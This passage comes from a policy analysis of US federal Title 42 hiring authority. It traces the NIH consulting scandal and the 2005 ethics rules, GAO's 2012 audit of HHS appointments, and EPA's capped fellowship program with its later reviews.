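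In March 2004, 118 of NIH's 17,526 employees had 196 consulting arrangements with drug or biotechnology companies. Of these arrangements, 173 included payment in cash and 49 involved stock.

That is under 1% of the workforce, but the percentage understates how common consulting was among scientists. The 17,526 employees included nurses, accountants and grant administrators, whom a drug company would have little reason to hire as consultants. The count also came three months after the newspaper story, and some scientists may well have ended their contracts by then.

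The panel proposed to ban industry consulting for senior managers and for staff who handled grants and contracts. Scientists doing research on human subjects could have no financial tie to an affected company without a waiver. Other research staff could still consult, within limits:

- Outside income could not exceed 50% of salary, or 25% from any one source.
- Paid outside work could take up no more than 400 hours a year, not counting writing.
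- Nobody could accept stock, stock options or other equity as payment.

These limits allowed more income from a single company than those NIH had dropped in 1995, but were stricter on hours. A scientist on $180,000 could have earned $45,000 from one company, compared with the old limit of $25,000 per company, and $90,000 in total.

The panel justified the ban on equity by comparing stock with patent royalties, which it was willing to allow. An invention's value is largely fixed when the scientist makes it, so later actions make little difference. A company's value can keep changing, so a scientist who owns part of it has a continuing reason to help it. The panel accepted that a ban would hurt small companies "with more promise than cash flow", which often cannot pay consultants in any other way, but it judged the risk to NIH's reputation to be worse. It knew of no other federal agency with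 such a ban.

The panel wanted more employees to file confidential disclosure reports, and it asked for a change in the regulations or the law so that NIH could decide which Title 42 staff should file public ones. It also recommended that employees disclose relevant outside interests in their publications and speeches, and to patients considering a study.

NIH had already begun to use the remedy it had neglected in 1994. On February 6, 2004, OGE agreed to treat 93 leadership posts as equivalent to those that required public financial disclosure. They included the directors, deputy directors, scientific directors and clinical directors of the institutes, but most laboratory chiefs remained exempt. Some of the 93 already filed publicly, but even if all had been new filers, the total would have risen only to about 220, or one in ten of the employees above the pay threshold.

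The panel also urged NIH to keep its authority to hire senior scientists under Title 42, and asked the department to consider raising the $200,000 ceiling for the most senior posts. It saw high pay and outside income as separate matters. It proposed to pay senior leaders more because their salaries lagged furthest behind the market and it wanted to ban them from consulting.

### The argument over outside work

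The panel let other scientists continue consulting because it agreed with much of their argument. Federal employees are generally free to earn money in their spare time. University scientists routinely consult, so a ban would make NIH less attractive to people who could work at a university. Congress had also pressed NIH for more than twenty years to turn its discoveries into products, and scientists who talk to companies help with that.

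The scientists' best argument for private consulting was that some useful conversations would not happen without it. A company that wants advice on an unreleased drug must reveal its secrets to the adviser, and will usually insist on a confidentiality agreement. An NIH scientist could not sign one as part of official duties but could do so as a private consultant.

Greenwood wanted evidence for the claim about recruitment. He asked what the turnover was among Title 42 staff and whether NIH had been a lesser institution before 1995. He pointed out that its scientists had since gained benefits including higher pay under Title 42, a doubled research budget and a share of patent royalties. Congress had abolished its own members' speaking fees and raised their salaries, and he saw no reason NIH could not do the same.

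He also quoted Josephine Johnston, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, who asked whether a scientist's advice already belongs to NIH if companies want it because of the scientist's NIH post. This objection is harder to answer than the one about bias because it applies even to a scientist whose judgment no fee could affect.

In *NIH announces new outside work restrictions*, Merrill Goozner of the Center for Science in the Public Interest argued that companies should be free to consult NIH scientists but should pay a general fund or the Treasury instead of the scientist. This would keep the exchange of ideas and remove the personal gain. It would not solve the confidentiality problem unless the government also changed its rules to let officials sign confidentiality agreements.

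The critics seem to have had the better case on recruitment. The panel found that most NIH research staff were already paid competitively, yet its proposals would have let them keep consulting while barring the underpaid leaders from it. If low pay was the reason for allowing outside income, the leaders had the stronger claim to it. This objection doesn't affect the argument that consulting helps scientific exchange, but that argument supports letting scientists talk to companies more than letting them keep the money.

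### The ban of February 2005 and the final rule

Zerhouni at first planned something close to the panel's proposals, with added limits on stock. In June 2004 testimony, the Department of Health and Human Services described his plan to prohibit holdings in individual drug and biotechnology companies, as the FDA did. FDA employees who filed a public or confidential financial report could not own such stock, and other employees could own up to $5,000 of it.

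On February 1, 2005, after more than a year of investigations, NIH director Elias Zerhouni went further and announced a ban on industry consulting for all NIH employees. He blamed "the activities of a few employees" for damaging the reputation of thousands, according to MDedge's *NIH Tightens Ethics Rules for All Employees*.

Dutton (2005) reported in *Stricter Bans on Certain Extracurricular Activities Could Have Impact on Industry* that, besides advice, the ban covered seats on company boards and scientific advisory boards, and paid teaching, speaking, writing and editing for the organizations concerned. The 96-page rule also restricted stock ownership and introduced annual reports on outside activities. Scientists called it punitive and draconian, and recruiters began getting calls from them within a week.

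The department had issued the February rule as an interim rule while it collected comments. The final rule, issued on August 25, 2005, kept the ban on industry consulting. Scientists could still do paid academic work with prior approval, such as teaching a university course, writing a general textbook, editing a journal or lecturing to doctors as part of their continuing education. They could also practice medicine, according to SSTI's *Ban on Outside Consulting with Industry Remains in Force*.

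The final rule restricted stock ownership much less than the FDA model did. Senior employees had to sell any holdings above $15,000 in any one "substantially affected organization", according to *The challenge for NIH ethics policies*. The limit applied to each organization separately, so a senior official could still own shares in a dozen drug companies. Employees also had to report their holdings in substantially affected organizations.

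Sidney Wolfe, who directed the health research group at the campaign organization Public Citizen, thought the department had conceded too much. He told MDedge that paid academic work was "riddled with loopholes", because the money for it often comes from industry. For example, a university can use a drug company's grant to pay a scientist for a lecture, so the company still pays the scientist indirectly.

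The new rules applied to employees whatever their pay plan, so a scientist could no longer escape an ethics rule simply by moving from the General Schedule to Title 42. HHS's *5 CFR §§ 5501-5502* (2005), a compilation of the final text, covers civilians, officers of the uniformed health corps and, except where a provision excludes them, part-time advisers.

The department had banned the consulting but had not closed the gap in public disclosure that had helped to hide it. NIH's *Positions Subject to Filing the Public Financial Disclosure Report*, a later list, names the institute leaders whom OGE had designated and otherwise keeps the old test of an employee's "rate of basic pay". Under OGE's reading of that test, a laboratory chief on a Title 42 salary would still have been exempt from public filing.

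### What happened to NIH's scientists afterwards

A survey of NIH research faculty later found that the share reporting any relationship with industry fell from 51.8% before the new rules to 33.2% after them. Consulting fell from 33.1% to 7.8%, and membership of companies' scientific advisory boards fell from 31.5% to 16.0%. Some consulting and board membership remained possible in restricted cases with closer oversight, which may be why neither disappeared.

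These figures are hard to reconcile with the panel's count of 118 consultants. The panel counted current, approved arrangements with drug and biotechnology companies among all staff in a single month. The survey covered only research faculty, relied on self-reports, and probably used a broader definition of consulting over a longer period. Even allowing for these differences, the gap between a third of the faculty and under 1% of the workforce is large. Consulting was probably common among the scientists whom companies would want to hire.

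Four in five of the scientists called the rules too restrictive, and 77% said the rules made it harder for NIH to do its job. Only 45% thought the rules had improved public trust in the agency, which was their main purpose.

Researchers published about as many articles after the rules as before, averaging 5.26 a year compared with 5.29. Their work for universities, journals and professional societies also changed little. This is evidence against the fear that a ban would isolate NIH from the rest of science.

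It is weaker evidence about recruitment. The number of articles per researcher would be the same if NIH had lost some of its best people and replaced them with others who published as often, and a survey of NIH's faculty cannot count the scientists who turned down jobs there. The calls to recruiters in February 2005 show that some scientists considered leaving, but not that any left. There is good evidence that the rules greatly reduced consulting, and fairly good evidence that research continued. It is still uncertain whether the rules prevented NIH from hiring or keeping some scientists.

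## 2006 to 2012: growth and audit at the health department

The 2005 ethics rules restricted NIH scientists' outside activities but not HHS's power to hire under Title 42, which HHS then used more. In July 2012, two days before its legal opinion on pay caps, GAO published an audit of HHS's use of sections 209(f) and 209(g) since 2006. It is probably the fullest public account of who held these appointments and what they earned. The audit started at 2006 because HHS personnel officials thought older records were unreliable, so there are no comparable figures for the years of the consulting scandal.

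### Growth by agency

HHS had 5,361 Title 42 appointees in 2006 and 6,697 in 2010, an increase of 25%. All but 27 of the 2010 appointees worked at NIH, the FDA or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Agency | 2006 | 2010 | Change | Share of all staff, 2010 | Share of researchers and clinicians, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 4,238 | 4,879 | +15% | 25% | 44% |
| FDA | 559 | 862 | +54% | 6% | 9% |
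| CDC | 512 | 929 | +81% | 10% | 16% |
| Other | 52 | 27 | −48% | – | – |
| Total | 5,361 | 6,697 | +25% | – | – |

NIH grew the most slowly of the three, but it was so much larger that it still accounted for almost half of the increase.

The 44% figure is probably a little high. GAO divided the total number of NIH's Title 42 appointees by its 11,040 researchers and clinicians, but some appointees worked in administration. Even so, Title 42 had become an ordinary way to hire scientists at NIH, although the department's regulation still treated special consultants as a last resort.

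NIH officials attributed the growth to the recession, which had shrunk research funding elsewhere and made government laboratories more attractive. FDA officials cited a 2007 law that widened the agency's duties and a new plan for protecting the food supply. The FDA also began a fellowship program that took in 145 people between 2008 and 2010, for up to two years each. CDC officials said they needed specialists for an overseas AIDS program and for emergency preparedness, and could not have found them without Title 42.

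The recession made more scientists willing to work at NIH. But ordinary federal pay should also be more competitive when other employers are cutting back, so the recession does not explain why NIH needed a special law to appoint them.

Robert Goldenkoff, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told a U.S. House subcommittee in September 2012 that health emergencies, including the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, were a key reason for the growth. The hiring figures only partly support this explanation. By 2008, before the pandemic, HHS had added 555 appointees, about 42% of the total increase. Growth was fastest in 2009, at nearly 8%, but almost half of that year's increase was at the FDA, where officials attributed the growth to the new law and the food plan.

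### Jobs and pay

Five occupations made up almost 60% of NIH's Title 42 appointees in 2010. The table gives GAO's figures for them, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Occupation at NIH | Appointees | Median base pay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff scientist | 1,103 | $114,000 | $82,000 to $200,000 |
| Research fellow | 666 | $69,000 | $45,000 to $112,000 |
| Senior investigator | 521 | $195,000 | $117,000 to $350,000 |
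| Clinical research nurse | 347 | $78,000 | $62,000 to $96,000 |
| Clinical fellow | 249 | $82,000 | $57,000 to $137,000 |

Senior investigators have tenure and run research programs. Staff scientists support those programs and may design experiments, but they do not start new programs.

Median base pay for the department's Title 42 appointees was about $101,000, and the average was about $116,000. Of these appointees, 1,461, or 22%, earned more than the General Schedule's ceiling, Executive Level IV, which was then $155,500. That group included 629 people who earned at least $199,700, the Level I rate for cabinet secretaries. Most of the highly paid appointees worked at NIH. The FDA's largest group, 340 staff fellows, had a median of about $92,000, and only three of them earned more than $155,500. Three-quarters of CDC's appointees were service fellows. Their median pay was about $100,000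 in senior posts, which required a doctorate, and about $71,000 in associate posts, which required a master's degree.

Nearly four in five appointees therefore earned salaries within the General Schedule's range. Some might still have earned less under it, because an ordinary appointment could have put them in a lower grade. But for much of this workforce, managers may have valued the freedom to choose and appoint people at least as much as the freedom to pay them more.

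The best evidence of how much Title 42 raised pay comes from 45 people who moved to it from another HHS pay system in 2010. Their base pay rose by $34,000 on average, but many lost retention payments and other extras, so their total pay rose by only about $14,000.

### The dispute over an "alternative pay scale"

At the September 2012 hearing, printed as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Title 42* (2014), members of Congress disagreed about whether Title 42 had outgrown its purpose. Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who had asked for the audit, said that an authority for exceptional cases had become almost an "alternative pay scale". Frank Pallone, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended it by citing Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute and was paid under Title 42. Barton agreed that Fauci was worth the money, but he doubted that the thousands of other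 appointees, whom he considered competent, were all exceptional.

The pay figures partly support him. The 347 nurses, with a median salary of $78,000, hardly seem to be the rare experts for whom Congress wrote the clause. When the chairman asked what justified their appointments, GAO's lawyer, Robert Cramer, replied that the law does not define a consultant, so a nurse could arguably be one. NIH was by then phasing out the nurse appointments, which had begun as a pilot scheme. Most Title 42 appointees, however, were not earning unusual salaries. Title 42 had become an alternative personnel system that paid high salaries to about a fifth of the people in it.

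Barton had introduced a bill to limit Title 42 appointees to 5% of HHS staff, or about 3,000 people by his estimate. It also capped pay at 150% of Executive Level I, or $299,550, and let the Secretary exempt up to 50 people from that cap. The department had set itself a lower limit of $250,000 on base pay that February. The bill's limit on numbers would have had a much larger effect, cutting the 2010 total by more than half.

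Goldenkoff asked whether a cap might be "too blunt of an instrument" and suggested stricter checks on each appointment instead. But he and Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat who opposed the caps, both liked the bill's requirement for an annual report to Congress. The bill did not become law.

### What officials credited to the authority

HHS officials told GAO that Title 42 let them hire quickly, match appointments to the length of a project and compete for scarce specialists. As their main example of quick hiring, they said the department used Title 42 during the 2009 pandemic to bring in experts to develop an H1N1 vaccine.

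GAO repeated this account without testing it. The audit does not give the number of experts, their jobs or the time saved. At the hearing Michael Burgess, another Texas Republican, asked why NIH had needed to look outside, since it had just received an extra $10 billion in stimulus money and the government had spent years preparing for emergencies. Goldenkoff answered that GAO had not examined NIH's capacity to respond. The example is good evidence that HHS used Title 42 in the emergency, but it does not show whether a faster form of ordinary hiring, such as direct hire, would have worked as well.

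Officials said that many NIH projects are short, so a temporary appointment can suit them better than a permanent job. This argument is easier to accept for fellowships than for special consultants, who could hold appointments with no end date. Barton objected that "indefinite" might mean 30 years. Goldenkoff said GAO had not seen this in its data, but the data covered only five years and could hardly have shown it.

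The department then weakened its own argument. Its February 2012 policy allowed temporary appointments under section 209(f) for up to five years, with unlimited extensions. According to the text printed by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, HHS withdrew that clause on April 2, less than seven weeks later, but kept the one on indefinite appointments. This apparently left fellowships under section 209(g) as the main Title 42 route for time-limited work.

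Officials had more support for their claim about scarce specialists. They named neuroscientists, researchers who study diet, and engineers who can run particle accelerators. In one file that GAO read, NIH gave specific reasons, which an outsider could check, for moving a radiologist to Title 42. Few radiologists had the same specialty, several with similar skills had recently left NIH, and this one would maintain equipment that several clinical trials depended on.

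Pallone also cited a survey of medical school salaries, in which an associate professor of radiology could earn $430,000. At the time, HHS capped total pay at $275,000 unless the Secretary approved more. Officials said NIH's reputation and advanced equipment helped make up for gaps like this one. The comparison is persuasive for senior doctors but of little use in judging the pay of a research fellow or laboratory scientist. House members asked GAO whether it had compared Title 42 salaries with those in companies and universities. GAO had not, because like-for-like comparisons are very hard to make.

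No study appears to have compared results with and without Title 42 authority, for example by tracking how long similar posts stayed vacant or how many scientists left. Goldenkoff told the subcommittee that GAO had no basis for judging whether 6,000 appointees were too many or too few. The benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the officials who used the authority.

### How GAO chose its files

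To find out whether HHS followed its own rules, the auditors read 63 personnel files. They chose the files from 1,502 cases, grouped by features they wanted to examine, such as a new appointment in 2010, a move from another pay system, or data that did not fit the purpose of the law. They read 23 of the files to settle doubts about the data, taking more from the most common kinds of oddity. They picked the other 40 at random from groups relevant to the department's written policy.

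GAO picked some of the files because their records looked strange, which probably raised the failure rate. Sampling this way helps find problems but is a poor measure of how common they are. GAO warned that its findings did not apply to Title 42 appointees as a whole.

The numbers are also small. The auditors doubted the scientific content of 5 of 28 posts. Even if those 28 had been a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly have been between about 6% and 37%.

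Two of the findings do have separate support. In August 2010, nine months before GAO began work, HHS's human resources office reviewed the use of section 209(f). The review found that the policy did not define "scientific", and that the agencies seemed to have used whatever meaning best suited the appointment. It also found that most files contained nothing about earlier efforts to recruit or keep someone by other means.

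### What the files lacked

| Requirement | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that other hiring routes had failed, section 209(f) | 28 | No proof in 23 |
| A scientific post, section 209(f) | 28 | Doubtful in 5 |
| Every test for a move from another pay system, section 209(f) | 6 | Met in 2 |
| A documented basis for pay, section 209(g) | 20 | Missing or inadequate in 11 |

The 23 files without proof are the most serious result, because the department's regulation allows the use of section 209(f) only when ordinary hiring has failed. The 2004 policy also required managers to document their earlier efforts before making an appointment. Managers may have tried ordinary hiring in these cases, but without the documents auditors cannot tell whether the appointments were necessary or just convenient.

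Even a file that GAO described as covering each requirement relied more on argument than on a failed search. The agency stated that the post was too senior for ordinary hiring, that it had considered the Service's uniformed corps, and that past efforts suggested recruitment bonuses would not be enough. All of that may have been true, but an agency could write much the same about almost any senior scientist.

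The five doubtful posts included one in pastoral care and others in quality assurance and data management. GAO accepted that most of them might require scientific knowledge and objected only that the files did not explain how. Without a definition of "scientific", neither managers nor reviewers had a clear standard for deciding whether a post qualified.

For employees moving from other pay systems, the 2004 policy required evidence of a national or international reputation, original work of major significance, leadership equal to that of a tenured professor, and skills useful to the agency. The radiologist was one of two people whose files documented all four. The files for a clinical research nurse and a medical technologist, whose skills NIH clearly wanted to keep, had no evidence of professorial leadership or an international reputation. HHS could not produce the documents for the other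 two. The department was using a test written for eminent scientists to retain support staff, so either the test or how it was applied was wrong.

The problem with fellows' pay began at HHS, which had no department-wide policy for section 209(g), so each agency wrote its own. The CDC limited fellows to the top of GS-15. The FDA limited their total pay to Executive Level IV but allowed exceptions. In 11 of 20 cases, the auditors could not find an adequate explanation of how the agency had set the salary.

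HHS did better in other respects. All the appointees in the section 209(f) files had the required education, and the files consistently explained their pay, although the policy did not explicitly require an explanation. The auditors also found a written justification for all six bonuses that they checked. The department could therefore keep good records, which makes the gaps in the fellows' files harder to excuse.

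Unfortunately, the audit did not cover conflicts of interest at HHS, where the consulting scandal had happened. GAO checked ethics compliance at the EPA but not at HHS, because HHS had not included ethics procedures in its Title 42 guidance. The audit therefore doesn't help in judging whether Title 42 scientists at HHS were obeying the 2005 rules.

### More than 400 ways to record an appointment

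HHS also could not count its appointees accurately, because its personnel system did not record their hiring authority consistently. Staff had to choose a general authority, such as Title 5 or Title 42, from a menu, but they entered the exact section in a free-text box that they could leave empty. GAO found thousands of records with no section and more than 400 different kinds of entry in the others. One clerk might type "209(f)" and another "special consultant" for the same authority, and a computer would count them as two. The paper forms in the files GAO read always recorded the section, so HHS had the information but could not easily add it up.

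Other parts of Title 42 allow agencies to hire people, and a record marked only "Title 42" could refer to any of them. When GAO asked for a list of appointees under sections 209(f) and 209(g), HHS included more than 600 people who did not belong on it. Officials said they had included doubtful cases to avoid an undercount.

Some of those 600 worked at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which is outside the Public Health Service and cannot legally use either clause. HHS had hired them under other laws but wrongly reported them as Title 42 appointments, which would have been unlawful. It had also given Congress inflated figures.

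The auditors cleaned up the data enough to produce a reliable total, but they could not work out how many people held each kind of appointment. This is a serious gap because the two clauses have different rules on tenure and pay. It also means the growth figures don't show whether HHS was adding mainly permanent scientists or temporary fellows. A required menu of appointment types would have prevented the problem, and an AI hiring authority could have one from its first appointment at almost no cost.

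### The policy of February 2012

On February 15, 2012, before the audit appeared, HHS replaced its section 209(f) policy, using the recommendations of its own 2010 review. The House Energy and Commerce Committee printed the new text with a list of the main changes.

| | Earlier policy | February 2012 policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientific position" | Not defined | Doing or managing research, product reviews or similar work that needs scientific expertise |
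| Minimum degree | Bachelor's | Doctorate, unless the agency head or a deputy approves an exception |
| Minimum experience | None | Equivalent to GS-13 |
| Limit on base pay | $350,000 | $250,000, unless the Secretary approves more |
| Limit on total pay | $375,000 | $275,000, unless the Secretary approves more |

Under the policy, managers were to offer the lowest salary that would secure the candidate, after considering factors such as current pay, competing offers and published salary surveys. Raises depended on performance, came at most once a year and were normally no more than 6%. Before using Title 42, an agency had to try ordinary hiring, searching as widely as it would for a Title 42 post, and document the attempt.

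The doctorate requirement would suit medical research better than AI evaluation, where some capable engineers have no advanced degree. The definition of a scientific position is more useful, because it covers people who review products as well as those who do research.

For certain NIH positions, HHS also dropped the requirement, unmet in 23 of the 28 files, that managers prove each time that ordinary hiring had failed. Other agencies could apply for the same exemption by submitting labor market data and evidence of past failures, none of it more than five years old. HHS's 2015 version of the policy lists exempt posts at NIH, CDC and the FDA. The NIH posts include most senior investigators, all tenure-track scientists and the directors of its institutes.

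So the department dealt with its worst audit result partly by exempting many of its most important scientists from the requirement. This is defensible because repeating a search that has failed several times wastes months, and one careful study of the market for a type of job is better evidence than a standard paragraph in every file. But the 2015 policy sets no date for checking whether a listed post still needs its exemption.

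In its September 2012 testimony, GAO called the new policy "a step in the right direction" but said it still did not do enough about documentation. The policy came with a template and a checklist, but the 2004 policy had also required written proof, and most of the files lacked it. A better form helps only if someone refuses to approve an appointment without it, and the new policy provided only for a "periodic" review by the department's human resources office, with no schedule.

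GAO recommended that HHS record the section of Title 42 used for every appointment, perhaps through a required menu, and document how each section 209(f) appointment met the policy. It also recommended that the planned policy on fellows require a written basis for their pay. HHS agreed to all three recommendations. In its reply, which GAO printed with the audit, the department said it had begun correcting its database and was planning a new personnel system, but it promised only to "explore the possibility" of adding the menu. It also said that the policy on fellows would require agencies to consider what a fellow could earn outside government.

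NIH director Francis Collins told a House subcommittee that his agency was also working on clearer rules for using the authority, according to Federal News Network's *GAO*. Goldenkoff said GAO would keep checking until HHS carried out the recommendations. It is unclear whether GAO ever closed the recommendations. The 2015 policy kept the definition of a scientific position and the documentation requirements, but raised the limits on base and total pay by $25,000 each.

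## From 2006: a small, capped version at the Environmental Protection Agency

EPA appointed 17 people under Title 42 in six years, all of them scientists in its Office of Research and Development, while the health department added more than 300 a year. EPA's program is much closer in size to an AI evaluation body than NIH's is. It also had two safeguards that the health department's program lacked: Congress limited the number of appointees, and EPA's Title 42 manual required an ethics check before any job offer.

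The idea came from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. In 2000 it recommended that EPA seek Title 42 authority so it could attract research leaders, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing EPA Science Capability for a Complex Future* (2024). EPA modeled its program on NIH's.

Congress granted the authority for a few years at a time and raised the limit in stages. In the table, the limits up to 2014 come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Justify How It Is Using Title 42 Hiring Authority* (2015), and the 2022 limits come from the National Academies.

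| From | Limit | Appointees in post |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2006 | 5 new appointments a year | 3 hired in 2006 |
| 2009 | 30 at one time | 17 in 2011 |
| 2014 | 50 at one time | 23 in February 2014 |
| 2022 | 75 in the research office, 25 in the chemicals office | 46 and none in 2023 |

EPA has been well below the limit in all of these counts since 2009. In 2012 it told GAO that it was recruiting for its 13 empty posts, but by February 2014 it had only six more fellows. Budgets or a shortage of candidates probably held the program back more than Congress's limit did.

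### How EPA set up the posts

Until at least late 2014, EPA used only section 209(g), the fellowship clause, so every appointment had an end date. The manual allowed terms from a year and a day to five years, with renewals of up to five years each, but in practice EPA gave everyone five years.

The agency could advertise a post, recruit someone directly or convert one of its own employees to a Title 42 appointment. It filled 14 of the 17 posts through advertised competition. Candidates needed a doctorate and a record of outstanding research in a relevant field. After the National Research Council warned that the doctorate rule might exclude many highly qualified scientists and engineers, EPA began a two-year pilot that let it waive the rule.

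Base pay started at the top step of GS-15, about $152,000 at EPA's North Carolina laboratories, and could reach $250,000. In December 2010, EPA began estimating what each candidate could earn outside government, given their education, experience and standing. It used these estimates to negotiate salaries with its next five fellows.

EPA could pay these salaries for fixed terms because it was not subject to the 1993 pay cap, which would have limited a five-year fellow at NIH to $155,500. EPA gets its money from the appropriations act for the Interior Department and the environment. EPA's own policy seems to have been the only limit on what its fellows earned.

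EPA's high minimum salary also seems to have avoided a problem at NIH, where the pay plan started too low to require scientists to file public financial reports, so their outside income stayed hidden. EPA's plan started at the top of GS-15, which is 130% of the bottom rate and above the 120% threshold for public filing. Its fellows filed public reports before they were hired and every year afterwards. The filing requirement may not cover the staff scientists EPA later added to the program, because their pay stops where the original fellows' pay began.

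EPA could make an offer only after an ethics official in its general counsel's office had reviewed and signed the candidate's disclosure report. If the report showed a possible conflict of interest, the official and the candidate wrote an ethics agreement setting out what the candidate had to do about it.

### Pay and early results

Twelve of the 17 fellows came from outside EPA, 11 of them from companies or universities and one from another federal agency. Eight of the 12 got a raise, three took a pay cut and one earned the same. Changes in annual pay ranged from a loss of $85,000 to a gain of $40,000. Eight of the 12 also received one-time recruitment payments of $10,000 to $50,000.

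The five who moved from other EPA jobs all got raises of $6,000 to $15,000. In 2010, salaries across the whole group ranged from about $153,000 to $216,000, with a median of about $171,000, so nobody was near the ceiling.

A third of the outside hires took the job for the same pay or less, which suggests that the work itself, or the chance to lead a research program, attracted some of them. But GAO's audit has no data on candidates who turned EPA down, and without it we can't tell whether the pay was high enough.

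EPA's favorite example of what the fellows achieved was the National Center for Computational Toxicology, which develops ways to predict, without animal testing, whether a chemical is harmful. Four fellows worked there in 2012, including the director and the lead scientist for bioinformatics. According to EPA (2015), the outside board that advises the research office found in April 2010 that the center's program had made "substantial progress" in its first four and a half years.

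The National Research Council's *The Use of Title 42 Authority at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010) reviewed the hiring program that same month, at EPA's request. It found that EPA had used the authority appropriately and that the appointees had already benefited research, with the toxicology center as a leading example. It compared Title 42 with EPA's other ways of filling senior posts and concluded that none served the same purpose. It recommended making the authority permanent and letting EPA's needs and budget determine the number of posts.

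The toxicology center is good evidence that the fellows did useful work, but weaker evidence that EPA needed Title 42 to get it done. The center opened in February 2005, before EPA made its first Title 42 appointment, and ordinary employees worked there too. No one seems to have compared it with a similar center that couldn't use Title 42.

### Two fellows who kept their stock

GAO read the files of 10 of the 17 fellows and found that EPA had followed its manual in nearly every respect. But it also found that two of the 10 had kept stock after EPA identified it as a possible conflict of interest.

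One candidate owned stock that EPA's lawyers thought could pose a conflict of interest. They told him he could be hired only if he sold it or stayed out of certain work. He agreed to sell, and EPA hired him. A year later, officials doing a routine review of his annual disclosure report found that he still owned the stock. They ordered him to sell it, and he did so immediately. EPA then reviewed the projects he had worked on in the meantime and concluded that none had involved a conflict. EPA said there had been confusion over who, if anyone, was supposed to check that he had sold.

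The other fellow had signed an ethics agreement that listed the companies whose stock he held. It required him to stay out of any matter affecting them unless he got a written waiver or his holding was small enough to be exempt. About a year later he asked for more time to file his annual report. While dealing with the request, EPA discovered that he had been working for about three days on a matter that its lawyers believed could affect one of the listed companies. They concluded that this was a conflict and told him to stop. He stopped at once, sold the stock and then resumed the work.

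The ethics lawyers never asked what he had done during the three days. Almost two years later, they told GAO that facts that had since emerged showed the matter had not affected the company enough to break the law.

EPA objected to GAO's account of this case. It wanted the report to add that the fellow had not yet visited a site connected with the work, and said it therefore knew of no evidence that he had taken part "personally and substantially", which the criminal law requires for a violation. GAO refused. It had reached no view of its own on whether he broke the law and had relied entirely on what EPA's lawyers concluded, both at the time and in later interviews. The documents showed that the lawyers had been worried about his taking part, whether or not he had visited the site.

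GAO had the better argument. EPA may well be right that no crime occurred, but its lack of evidence is weak support because it did not ask what the man had been doing. Giving advice counts as taking part under the conflict-of-interest law, and a scientist can give advice without visiting a site.

GAO chose the ten files to cover different laboratories, backgrounds and pay levels, so two in ten is not a reliable rate for the program. In both cases, the process failed at follow-up. EPA's lawyers had spotted the stock before the fellow started work and given sensible instructions, but nobody checked whether the fellow had followed them. EPA learned of the problem only because annual reports were due.

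GAO recommended that EPA require fellows to prove, within a reasonable time after starting work, that they had done what they agreed to do. EPA disagreed with this too. It had already begun copying local ethics officials on its warning memos and said it planned to make employees confirm sales and recusals. GAO kept the recommendation because EPA had given no date for carrying out the plan.

By 2015 EPA required new appointees to confirm to its lawyers that they had dealt with any conflict of interest, for example by selling stock. This was an improvement, but it still relied on employees to report their own sales. EPA could add a firm deadline and require a copy of the brokerage statement at almost no cost.

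### Did EPA need Title 42?

After GAO asked whether EPA followed its rules, EPA's inspector general asked in a March 2015 audit whether the agency needed Title 42 for these posts at all.

Ordinary civil servants had previously held 19 of the 23 posts then filled under Title 42, at lower salaries. Eighteen of the appointees were in scientific leadership, mostly as directors. Four had already worked at EPA and received raises between $6,149 and $17,700 when they moved to Title 42, although the auditors considered their jobs unchanged. The manual called for a yearly process to decide where to use the authority, but when the auditors asked for the plans, they received a slide presentation that contained no plan.

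EPA replied that a post's past holders did not show whether the agency could fill it again. Many of the 19 posts had been vacant for years, it said, because it could not compete for the right people. It had hired 19 of the 23 appointees from outside the federal government, and had put all but one of the internal candidates through a competition. The exception was a leading expert in computational toxicology who kept getting job offers from elsewhere.

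Long vacancies would be strong evidence of need, but the hiring files contained little to show that ordinary methods had failed. EPA pointed out that none of its policies required such proof, and the inspector general agreed that neither the law nor the manual did. EPA's rule was therefore even looser than the health department's, which required managers to document a failed search, though they seldom did.

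Part of the difficulty was a shortage of executive slots rather than low pay. The government limits how many members of the Senior Executive Service an agency can have, and the research office had left some leadership jobs empty for long periods because it had no slots for them. The National Research Council had recommended using Title 42 to fill these jobs. One director told the auditors that without it the office would have had to hire at a lower level. Another said he would not have taken his post without the higher pay. But in 2010, 11 of the 17 fellows earned less than Executive Level II, which some agencies could already pay in ordinary senior scientific posts. More executive slots might have solved much of the problem without a special law.

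Renewals were also fairly loose. Six of the 23 had begun a second term by February 2014, and half of the memos recommending renewal included no plans or goals for the new term. EPA had told GAO that it intended to keep fellows for only a short time, while their field remained a priority. A memo about past achievements seems a poor basis for judging whether a field is still a priority.

The inspector general wanted EPA to give staff access to a memo for each appointment showing why ordinary hiring would not work and why the field was critical. EPA offered to write a request memo for each appointment and keep it in agency records. It also added market salary data to the manual's process for justifying posts. The inspector general did not think these steps made the decisions open enough and listed the recommendation as unresolved.

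### Expansion, and the end of the research office

By 2023 the research office had twice as many Title 42 appointees as in 2014, though they were still less than 3% of its workforce. Nearly half worked in the successor to the toxicology center. EPA had also begun using section 209(f) for its science leaders and senior advisers, and planned to give about three-quarters of its Title 42 posts to working scientists instead of managers.

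The National Academies reviewed the program for Congress in 2024 and praised it, but had two main reservations. One was the $250,000 pay ceiling, which had not changed since 2006 and had lost 35% of its buying power, while NIH had raised its own to $350,000. EPA's senior scientists were by then paid about $229,000 on average, so the ceiling had started to limit pay. The National Academies recommended raising it to match NIH's, and higher for engineers and data scientists if market studies supported it.

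The reviewers were also concerned about a lack of open competition. EPA had filled about 59% of its Title 42 posts without advertising them, whereas in the early years it had advertised more than four-fifths. Hiring still typically took four to six months. The reviewers thought most, if not all, posts should be filled competitively, with search committees that included outsiders. They also wanted an independent review of the program every five years.

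This favorable assessment is not entirely independent of the one in 2010. Thomas Burke, a public health professor, chaired the earlier committee and sat on the later one, and he had served as EPA's science adviser, according to the National Academies' *New Report Calls on Congress to Expand EPA’s Title 42 Authority*. He knew the program well, but someone with no ties to the agency might have questioned more closely whether ordinary hiring would have been enough.

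The committee also repeated the call for permanent authority, partly because it would ease concerns about appointments ending or not being renewed. Congress did not act on this before the authority came up for renewal again at the end of September 2025.

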